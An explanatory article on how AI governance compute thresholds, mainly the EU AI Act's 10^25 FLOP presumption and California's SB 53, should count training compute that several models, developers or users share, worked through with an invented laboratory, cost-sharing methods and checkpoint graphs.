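# How to count compute that several AI models, developers or users share under governance thresholds

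## What compute thresholds count, and where sharing makes the count unclear

A compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an artificial intelligence (AI) model once its training has taken more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The best-known one is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) carries systemic risk. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

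A compute threshold is easy to apply when a developer trains one model, once, from scratch. But in much current development, some computation serves more than one model or party. A developer trains one large model and makes several products from it, or uses one model to write training text for another. Firms build on weights that other firms have published, and cloud companies run one model for many customers on the same chips. A single-number threshold does not specify which model's or party's total should include this shared computation.

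### The operations behind a model

These laws measure compute as a number of operations. The unit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate would then be its speed. A compute threshold concerns only the total, and a slow chip can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer.

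A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts those numbers. In a forward pass, the model processes some text and produces its predictions. In a backward pass, the training program works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and it then adjusts the weights slightly. Running a finished model for a user, which engineers call inference, takes only forward passes. Much of the computation that improves models today also consists of forward passes, which don't change any weights when they run, and this is one reason compute is hard to count.

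Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a large, varied dataset that gives the model its general knowledge. Everything they do to the weights afterwards is called post-training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A scoring procedure rates them, and the training program updates the weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can continue or new models can start. Most sharing begins with copying a checkpoint, which takes almost no computation, however much went into producing the checkpoint.

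FLOP is a precise unit, but there is no agreed list of which computation to add up. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates of "training compute" typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The AI Act's measure is broader. Both usually exclude inference for users. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but the same paper points out that a widely used model's answers can together exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

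### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces this part of the AI Act, interprets the law. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They describe two methods for estimating compute and allow others, if the developer believes its figure is accurate within 30 per cent.

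One method starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with repeated tokens counted each time. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The guidelines give the example of Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Their Model C has only 600 million parameters but a higher total, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

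The approximation suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. For example, the documentation for Model B, an image generator, gives 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, which is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds (N × L). Multiplying this by a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent gives about 10^23 FLOP.

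For a single run on dedicated machines, the two methods should roughly agree, but they diverge where work overlaps. The formula 6 × P × D covers tokens that went through both a forward and a backward pass. Generating text without training uses about 2 × P operations per token, and someone has to decide separately whether to add that. The hardware formula includes everything the chips did during the period, even work for a second model if two jobs shared the cluster. Both methods measure the size of a computation, so assigning it to a model requires a further rule.

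### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; evaluation and mitigation of risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
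| California SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents; a published safety framework as well for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's legislature also chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in its 2025 RAISE Act, which it has since amended. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the subject.

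The two European figures differ in legal weight. The AI Act itself contains the 10^25 figure, whereas 10^23 comes from the guidelines, which use it to indicate when a model is general enough for the basic duties. Some models pass 10^23 and still fall outside those duties. For example, the European Commission says that a system that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model. At 10^25, the developer may also argue that its model is an exception, but the developer carries the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on safety measures already in place, because the guidelines treat them as managing a risk that still exists.

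The two figures also use different counts, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that directly contribute to parameter updates. For the 10^25 test, they use cumulative training compute, which also includes compute for other activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating private training text.

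A law firm's note has caused some doubt about which version of the guidelines applies. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July 2026, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The European Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 and showed no revision as of 1 May 2026. The note also describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, and 18 July 2026 was a Saturday. An error in the note's dates is by far the most likely explanation, and no revised text has come to light.

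### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers want to identify the most capable models before anyone can do harm with them. Capability is hard to measure in advance, but compute is easier. Researchers have found that a model's error on unfamiliar data falls smoothly as compute, parameters and data grow, which is called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The article replies that this scoring is often appropriate, because users of a calculation need it to be correct.

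Compute thresholds also have administrative advantages. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large run starts, so it can estimate the total compute before the model exists. The EU rules rely on this. The provider must make its estimate before the large pre-training run, and if the estimate exceeds 10^25, it must notify the Commission without waiting for training to finish. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's lifecycle. Outsiders such as data centre owners can in principle check a figure without seeing the developer's methods. Universities and small companies are also unlikely to reach a high threshold, because very large runs are expensive. For its lower threshold, the European Commission mentions the more modest advantage that compute combines model size and the amount of training data into one number.

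The relation between compute and capability changes over time, however. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a result that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also reports that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now get large gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers, from training data that other models write, and from self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. All of these rely on inference-style computation, some of which happens after training.

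The problem is serious if a threshold is meant to measure danger, and less so if it only selects models for a closer look. Another paper titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends using compute as an initial filter, followed by evaluations and risk assessments to determine which precautions a model needs. Erben and colleagues would aim the filter at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that level requires. They also propose counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with exclusions only where clear criteria support them.

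### The review of the 10^25 figure

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it adopts itself without putting the Act through the full legislative process again.

By the summer of 2025, the Commission was under pressure to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission intended to brief the member states that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities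 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note that MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

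The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, a date also given in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2025.

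As far as public records show, the threshold was still 10^25 in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the 18 November meeting at which the Commission and the member states discussed how the Act was working, and it mentions no new threshold. This is weak evidence, because a draft could be in preparation without appearing in a summary. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify what developers claim about their compute. They object that the heaviest duties in the Act depend on companies' own declarations.

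Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to shift over time. On this view, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that compute for notable and frontier models grew by four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64 to 125. A regulator concerned with one dangerous ability would instead lower the threshold, because better algorithms allow models to reach that ability with less compute. The Act's wording favours the comparison with the most advanced models, so advocates of a higher threshold have the better legal argument. A new threshold would still leave open which compute to count towards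 a model's total.

### Operations, models and parties

To report a compute total, a developer has to decide which operations count, which model they count towards, and which party is responsible for the total.

Under the EU guidelines, a provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, does not count. Rollouts, generated datasets and abandoned experiments fall between weight updates, which clearly count, and safety tests, which clearly do not. Another law can count different operations, so two laws with the same compute threshold may cover different models.

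It can be hard to decide which model compute should count toward, because a developer may release a dozen versions of something it regards as one product. The European Commission defines "model" broadly. It treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and includes in that lifecycle anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. Regulators could instead count compute separately for each version, but they would then have to decide whether to count the shared pre-training run in full for every version or divide it among them.

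The AI Act places the duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A laboratory selling its own model is clearly the provider. The answer is less clear for a downstream modifier, a firm that changes someone else's model, and the guidelines decide it by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The chips may belong to yet another company, which has the best record of how many operations were run but little idea of what they were for.

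When computation is shared, the different reasons for using compute as a threshold can lead to conflicting counts. If compute stands for capability, a model built from a checkpoint that took a lot of compute to train should count that compute, whoever did the training, because the model inherits the checkpoint's abilities. If compute stands for the developer's resources, the compute used to train the checkpoint is not evidence of the resources of a small firm that downloaded it for free. Regulators did not have to choose between these two readings when a single developer trained a model in a single run.

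### An invented laboratory

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a laboratory trains a dense base model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 200 × 10^9 × 7 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training would take about 20 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with the peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and the 50 per cent utilisation used in one of the EU guidelines' examples. The laboratory saves the result as a checkpoint and starts the rest of its work from there.

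| Computation | What comes of it | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Base model | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Further training of the base model | Assistant model | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Further training of the base model, mainly reinforcement learning | Reasoning model | 1.2 × 10^24, of which 0.8 × 10^24 generates rollouts |
| A further branch from the base model | Nothing; the laboratory discards it | 1.5 × 10^24 |
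| Text generation by the reasoning model | A dataset of 1 trillion tokens | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Training of a small model | Student model | 0.72 × 10^24 |
| Retraining by another firm | Modified version of one of the laboratory's models | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Generating the dataset takes so little compute because it requires only forward passes, which use two operations per parameter for each token. With 200 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the total is 0.4 × 10^24 operations. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, for which the usual formula gives 0.72 × 10^24 operations. Some of those tokens come from the reasoning model's dataset and the rest from elsewhere. The laboratory generated the full trillion tokens, however many the student used.

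Several of these computations could be counted in more than one place. The assistant, the reasoning model and the other firm's version were all built on the base model, which took 8.4 × 10^24 operations to train. Two thirds of the work on the reasoning model went into rollouts, which changed no weights until the training program had scored them. The engineers may have learned something from the discarded branch, although no product uses its weights. The student model gained part of its ability from a model 25 times its size, although the two never shared any weights.

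No single line in the table reaches 10^25, so a model in this family can pass the European threshold only if lines are added together. The counting rule determines which lines to add.

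## Counting shared compute in full or dividing it

There are two basic ways to count a computation that several models depend on. Counting in full assigns all of it to each model. Dividing splits it among the models, so that the shares add up to the operations performed. In the invented laboratory's case, three models descend from the base model: the assistant, the reasoning model and the other firm's version. Counting in full adds 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP to each model's total, while dividing equally adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

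The table adds each model's own further training to these amounts, with all figures in units of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the other firm started directly from the base model.

| Model | Own further training | Total with the base counted in full | Total with the base divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.6 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning model | 1.2 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Other firm's version | 3.0 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
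| Sum | 4.8 | 30.0 | 13.2 |

The other firm's version passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the base model's compute counts in full, but all three models fall well below it if that compute is divided among them.

Whether to count shared compute in full or divide it depends on what the total is for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for common compute accounting standards and lists uses for them, including company budgets, environmental reporting, tracking how compute is distributed, and assessing the risks of larger models. For thresholds, three purposes matter most: flagging capable models, placing duties on a party, and adding up the compute of a sector or country.

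### The argument for counting in full

The argument for counting shared compute in full has three premises: thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, a derived model keeps the capability that its ancestor's training produced, and deriving other models from the same ancestor does not reduce that capability. If all three are true, the ancestor's compute is evidence of every derived model's capability, however many there are. Lawmakers have not set out the argument in these steps, but each premise has some support.

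The premise about capability fits the European threshold well. The European Commission justifies the 10^25 presumption on the grounds that cumulative training compute is a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes training compute as a proxy for capability. The premise would be false for a law that used compute only to identify wealthy companies.

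It is also usually safe to assume that a model inherits the abilities of its base model. A copied checkpoint behaves exactly like the original, and further training normally builds on existing abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once the compute used for fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the initial training compute. The assistant's further training used about 7 per cent of the base model's compute, and the reasoning model's used just over 14 per cent. On that evidence, most of their ability comes from the base model. The 2 per cent figure is probably too low for reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but a larger gain would not weaken the assumption, because the model would still have the base model's abilities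 in addition to any new ones.

Counting shared compute in full overstates what a model can do if its developer has shrunk it or trained it so narrowly that it has lost much of its general ability. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that two models made from the same base often, but not always, behave alike. The overstatement is tolerable for a threshold that only selects models for a closer look.

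Other models derived from the same weights take nothing away from a given model, because a laboratory can copy the weights from a finished training run a thousand times and every copy is as capable as the first. Two training jobs on the same chips, by contrast, compete for time, so each gets less of it.

The European guidelines follow the same logic. If a developer builds a model from existing weights, the European Commission wants the compute used to train those weights included in the new model's cumulative total. The annex on training compute gives no formula for splitting it among several descendants. Five months before this guidance, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* had pointed out that the AI Act did not make clear whether reuse counted when the starting model was below the threshold. The guidance filled that gap, but the paper had proposed a different remedy,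 which was to allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when applying thresholds to reused models, apparently because a developer who starts from a finished model can reach the same capability with far less new compute. Counting in full is easier to check because it relies on compute that somebody used and could have recorded, whereas a saving has to be estimated against a training run that never took place.

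### What dividing does to a threshold

Dividing the base model's compute makes each derived model's total depend on how many others share that base. With three derived models, each is assigned 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP from the base, and with ten, each is assigned 0.84 × 10^24. With 85, the share falls below even the lower European threshold of 10^23, although all 85 could be nearly identical to the base and just as capable. A developer could therefore lower every model's count, at almost no cost, by releasing more variants.

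A developer's count could also change without any action by the developer. Suppose the other firm's version were the only model derived from the base. Its total would be 11.4 × 10^24, above the European threshold. If the laboratory then released the assistant, two models would share the base, and the total for the firm's version would fall to 7.2 × 10^24. The rules would no longer apply to the firm, even though it had not changed its model. If the laboratory later withdrew the assistant, the firm would be back above the threshold.

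Dividing shared compute also poses a practical problem. The European guidelines require providers to estimate compute before pre-training, when nobody knows how many models will descend from the run. If the developer publishes the weights, it may never find out, because anyone can download them and make a private version. Counting in full avoids this problem, since a model's total depends only on its own ancestors.

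Casper and colleagues take a similar position out of concern about gaming. They would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, because a narrow accounting standard gives developers a reason to move work outside it. They do not discuss dividing a base model's compute among its variants, but doing so would create the same incentive.

Counting shared compute in full can push many nearly identical variants over the threshold separately, and a regulator might then receive ten evaluations of what is effectively one model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such duplication may be impractical. They suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or "model families" instead of single models, although they leave the details open. Applying duties to groups of models is a better solution than dividing the compute, because one evaluation could cover several closely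 related models and each model's compute total would still reflect its capability.

### Placing duties on a party

Neither counting rule is a good guide to who should provide the attention a model needs. Counting the base in full gives the other firm's version a total of 11.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the firm performed only 3.0 × 10^24 of them. Dividing the base gives 5.8 × 10^24, an amount that no party used. If compute is meant to indicate a party's resources, the relevant figure is the compute that party used itself. That is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the firm and 12.82 × 10^24 for the laboratory, including the discarded branch, the generated dataset and the student model.

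Casper and colleagues propose a version of this approach that counts the compute a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, but not the compute behind open resources that it obtains for free. They exempt open resources because records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent, and because everyone already has access to the capabilities these resources provide. If the laboratory had published the base model, the other firm would therefore count only its own 3.0 × 10^24. If the firm had paid for access to the weights, the compute behind the base model would presumably count as a purchase.

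If free resources are exempt, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining training. To close this loophole, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the new project began, for example within six months. They also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. Otherwise one company could train and publish the base model, and its partner could add the last 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Neither would have used 10^25 operations, although the finished model would have taken 11.4 × 10^24. Their definition depends on a formal agreement, so companies with only an informal understanding might still escape it.

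A law concerned with both a model's capability and a party's resources should use one test to decide whether the model needs safeguards and another to decide who must provide them. The European guidelines already have a separate test for downstream modifiers, based on the size of the modification.

### Totals for a sector or a country

Counting shared compute in full overstates the compute used when the models' totals are added together. The three models in the table sum to 30.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but their training runs used 13.2 × 10^24. The difference of 16.8 × 10^24 comes from counting the base model's compute three times instead of once. The error grows with the number of variants. Ten models made from the base with negligible further training would sum to 84 × 10^24, although the laboratory used only 8.4 × 10^24.

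If shared compute is counted in full for every model, adding the models' totals counts it more than once. This doesn't affect a threshold, because a regulator compares each model with 10^25 FLOP separately and has no reason to add the totals. But it is a serious problem for a ministry that wants to know how much compute its AI industry uses, or for a researcher comparing two countries. A country whose developers release many variants would appear to have done far more training than one whose developers release few.

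Dividing removes the double counting but still gives the wrong total here. Its sum of 13.2 × 10^24 omits the discarded branch, the generated dataset and the student model, because none of them belongs to the three models in the table. The laboratory and the other firm together used 15.82 × 10^24. The simplest way to reach that figure is to add up computations instead of models, counting each computation once. For national totals, a statistician would also have to assign compute either to the country where the chips are or to the one where the developer is based, and apply the same choice to every run.

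Dividing shared compute is useful when someone needs a figure for each model and needs those figures to add up to the total. A company might split the cost of its base model across several product budgets, or publish energy figures for each product that together don't exceed the company's total use. Economists and environmental accountants have worked on such problems for decades.

### The airport game

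In economics, the airport problem is how to divide the cost of a runway among the airlines that share it. Large planes need a longer runway than small planes, and one built for the largest plane can serve all the others at no extra cost. Littlechild and Owen's 1973 paper, *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives the same result as the Shapley value, a general method for dividing costs or gains.

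The Shapley value imagines the participants arriving one at a time. Each pays whatever cost its arrival adds, and its final share is the average over all possible orders of arrival. In symbols, the share of participant i is:

share of i = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that contains i. The number of participants in the group is s, the total number of participants is n, and c(S) is the cost of serving the group. The exclamation marks denote factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which the rest of the group arrives first and i arrives next. In the airport game, c(S) is the cost of the runway that the group's largest plane needs.

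A training run with an early release has the same structure, though this is an analogy, since the literature on airport problems does not discuss AI. Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint after 6 units of compute and continues the run to 10 units for the final model. If the checkpoint is counted first, it is assigned 6 units and the final model is assigned the other 4. If the final model is counted first, it is assigned all 10 and the checkpoint none. Averaging over the two orders gives the checkpoint (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 units and the final model (4 + 10) / 2 = 7.

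A quicker calculation gives the same answer. Both models need the first 6 units, so each gets 3. Only the final model needs the last 4, so it gets all 4.

Other shares are also defensible. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys a range of rules for setting them. An equal split would give 5 and 5. A split in proportion to what each participant would need alone gives 3.75 and 6.25. Assigning each participant only what it needs beyond the next smaller one gives 6 and 4. All three splits satisfy Thomson's basic condition that no group should be assigned more than it would need if served alone.

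One reason to prefer the 3-and-7 split is that the checkpoint's share does not depend on what happens after its release. If the developer extended the run from 10 to 20 units, the checkpoint's share would still be 3 and the final model's would be 17. Under the equal-split rule, capped by the same condition, the checkpoint's share would rise from 5 to 6 because of training it never received. Thomson reports a proof that only the 3-and-7 rule has this independence and also treats equal participants equally.

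The method also works for branching families. Thomson describes an extension to trees that divides each segment equally among its users. Applied to the laboratory, it gives exactly the divided totals in the table, because three models share the base and each has its own branch. Prompts that begin with the same stored text have a similar branching structure. The extension does not cover networks with loops, which can arise when a developer merges two branches into one model.

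Someone would still have to decide who counts as a participant. If the laboratory also released the base model as a separate product, the base would have four users and each share would fall to 2.1 × 10^24. The mathematics does not determine whether an internal or withdrawn model should also have a share.

For a capability threshold, the method fails for a more basic reason, because a model's share can fall without the model becoming less capable. Thomson lists it as desirable that a newcomer never increases what the others pay, and airlines would welcome another contributor. But if the developer in the example released a second model at 6 units, the shares would become 2, 2 and 6, and the original checkpoint's share would drop from 3 to 2 even though it was no less capable than before. When airlines share the cost of a runway, each plane can still use the full length it needs. The Shapley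 value divides that cost, whereas a capability threshold is concerned with the equivalent of the length, which is all the compute used to train the model.

### Life-cycle assessment

Environmental accountants face a similar problem when one process yields several products. Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For a dairy that makes cheese and whey, the analyst has to decide how much of the milk's emissions to assign to each. Under the international standard ISO 14044, the analyst should first try to avoid dividing the effects among products, either by separating the process into parts that serve only one product or by widening the analysis to include the additional products. If that is impossible, the analyst should divide the effects according to an underlying physical relationship. If that is impossible too, the analyst can use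 another basis, such as the products' economic value. The shares must add up to the original total.

The advice to separate processes also applies to compute. A developer can assign the assistant's further training to the assistant and the reasoning model's to the reasoning model, which leaves only the base to divide. The later steps are much less helpful. Milk solids end up in either the cheese or the whey, but all of the base model's weights go into every derived model, so there is no physical quantity to split. The base could be divided by economic value, but the shares would change with sales. If the assistant earned 80 per cent of the revenue from the three models, it would be assigned 6.72 × 10^24 FLOP of the base. This might be reasonable for a product budget, but a regulator should not use it, because selling more subscriptions does not make a model more capable.

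Practitioners also distinguish attributional from consequential assessment. An attributional assessment assigns a product its share of existing effects, while a consequential assessment estimates how a decision would change total effects. Suppose the laboratory has trained the base and is deciding whether to cancel the assistant. Cancelling it would save only 0.6 × 10^24 operations, because the base already exists. If the laboratory and the other firm dropped all three derived models at that stage, they would save 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Neither figure includes the base's compute, although all three models depend on it.

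Consequential figures are therefore useful for deciding whether to start another run or for estimating how much compute a proposed ban would save. They are a poor basis for a capability threshold because a powerful model would have a tiny total whenever someone had already trained the model it was built from.

### Deliberate double counting in carbon accounts

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, deliberately allows some double counting. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions in its value chain, including those of suppliers and customers. Emissions from a steelmaker's furnace therefore fall under the steelmaker's Scope 1 and under the Scope 3 of a carmaker that buys the steel. Both companies report these emissions because each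 can help reduce them.

The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* explains that no other company should report a firm's Scope 1 emissions as its own Scope 1, and that the same applies to Scope 2. Many companies may report the same emissions under Scope 3. The article warns that a figure that counts emissions more than once will tend to look larger than one that doesn't, so comparing them directly can mislead.

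This separation is the most useful of these tools for compute thresholds. A regulator could require a direct entry for every computation, reported once by one party. It could also require an inherited entry for every model, containing the full compute of its ancestors. The other firm would report 3.0 × 10^24 operations as direct and 8.4 × 10^24 as inherited. The regulator would add the two to test the model against a threshold. A statistician calculating a national total would add only the direct entries, which come to 15.82 × 10^24 for the laboratory and the firm together.

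Such a system would need a clear rule naming one party to report the direct entry. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute notes that even Scope 1 and Scope 2 are not perfectly exclusive in practice, because companies draw their organisational boundaries differently. With compute, a cloud company might report a training run because it owns the chips, while the developer reports the same run because it ordered the training.

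The date of the compute would matter too. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute criticises Scope 3 for combining annual emissions with emissions over a product's whole life and presenting the result as one year's total. Counting inherited compute can lead to the same mistake. If the laboratory trained its base model one year and the other firm modified it the next, the firm's version would correctly count as 11.4 × 10^24 towards a threshold, but only 3.0 × 10^24 of that would belong in the second year's national statistics.

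## Checkpoints and families of models

The invented laboratory trains two copies of its base checkpoint differently to make the assistant and the reasoning model. After release, it could update either model, compress it so that it costs less to run, or average the two models' weights to make a third. These steps usually take far less compute than pre-training, so a developer can make dozens of models from one large run.

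The compute in a lineage of this kind is easiest to count with a graph. Each node is a checkpoint, and each arrow runs from a checkpoint to one the developer made from it. The figure at each node includes only the operations used to make that checkpoint from its parents, not the compute it inherits. The graph below shows the laboratory's base model, the two models it made from the base, and a possible merger of those two, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

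```
Base model (8.4)
 ├──> Assistant (0.6) ────────┐
 │                            ├──> Merged model (almost 0)
 └──> Reasoning model (1.2) ──┘
```

Saving checkpoints more often adds nodes to the graph but doesn't change the compute totals. If the laboratory had also saved a copy after 5 of its 7 trillion tokens, the graph would have a node of 6.0 followed by one of 2.4, which still add up to 8.4.

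The nodes have to be checkpoints because product names can hide the order in which training happened. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the pre-trained base of another of its models, V3. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling R1, which means training V3 on R1's outputs. In a graph of products, each model would be an ancestor of the other, so nobody could add up the ancestors' compute without going in a circle. A graph of checkpoints avoids this because the shared base came first, DeepSeek trained an R1 checkpoint from it, and the finished V3 drew on the base's weights and on text from the R1 line.

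### Three ways to add up the graph

The path sum adds the compute of every node on the path from the first checkpoint to a given model. For the reasoning model, the sum is 8.4 + 1.2 = 9.6, just under the European threshold of 10 in these units.

The family sum adds the compute of the first checkpoint and of everything the developer made from it. For the base, the assistant and the reasoning model, it is 8.4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 10.2, just over the threshold. It excludes the discarded branch and the other firm's version, which raise separate questions.

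The distinct-ancestor sum adds a model's own compute and that of every checkpoint it descends from, counting each checkpoint once. In symbols:

sum for model m = Σ c(v), over every v in A(m)

Here c(v) is the compute at node v, and A(m) is the set containing m and all its ancestors. Because A(m) is a set, an ancestor that m reaches by two routes adds its compute only once. The result equals the path sum except where separate lines of descent rejoin, as they do in the merged model.

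Suppose the laboratory made three assistants instead of one, each with 0.6 of further training, and no reasoning model. If it trained each one separately from the base, every path sum would be 9.0. If it trained each one from the previous one, the last would have a path sum of 10.2. The family sum would be 10.2 either way, although only the second arrangement gives any model all of that training. The path sum is therefore the better measure for a threshold that uses compute as a proxy for capability. The family sum is more useful for measuring how much compute a developer has put into one base.

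The family sum can also change a model's status without any change to the model. Suppose the laboratory released the assistant first, with a total of 9.0, and later trained the reasoning model. The family would cross the threshold after 1.0 of the 1.2 units of further training, and the assistant would cross with it. Dividing shared compute has a similar defect, but with that method another company's decision could cause the change. In this example, one developer controls both models and can predict the crossing.

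### What the AI Act treats as one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experiments may precede this run and fine-tuning may follow it. The provider's later work belongs to the same lifecycle, so the Commission counts the laboratory's base, assistant and reasoning models as one model, even if they are sold under different names. The guidelines justify this broad definition on the practical ground that developers distil, merge and quantise models (quantising means storing the weights less precisely), and these interlinked steps make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

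The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), an earlier draft from the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, drew a narrower boundary. It separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A new large pre-training run always created a distinct model. A provider's changes to its own model could also create one if they used more than a third of the compute at which the relevant duties began. That limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the duties on systemic risk and about 3 × 10^21 for the basic duties, because the draft put the lower threshold at 10^22 instead of 10^23.

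The assistant's 0.6 × 10^24 and the reasoning model's 1.2 × 10^24 are both far above the draft's lower limit and below its higher one. Under the draft's rules, the laboratory would therefore have had to document each separately, as distinct models, but carry out a single systemic-risk assessment for both, as versions of the same model, if that model was above 10^25.

The final guidelines contain no such limit for the original provider. A briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), notes the change and concludes that when the same provider does the work, only a new large pre-training run now appears to create a new model. A laboratory could thus use more compute for reinforcement learning than it used for pre-training and still have the same model.

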